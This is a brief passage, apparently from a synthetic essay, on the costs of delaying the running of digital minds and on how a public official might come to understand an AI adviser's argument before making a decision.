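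Delay also has drawbacks. While the computers stand idle, the contented minds they could run don't exist. Ending a short trial could harm the minds in it, so a trial may not be a good compromise. Other organisations may go ahead in the meantime, which is one reason Dai doubts that a long pause would work.

People also have to learn faster than the problem grows. This is more realistic if the public body settles on one argument to understand, because the official then doesn't have to keep up with every new version of the adviser. The examiners could decide when the official is ready. But a postponement with no deadline can become a permanent refusal that nobody has justified, and an official who still doesn't understand the argument when a deadline arrives must either refuse or rely on a verdict.
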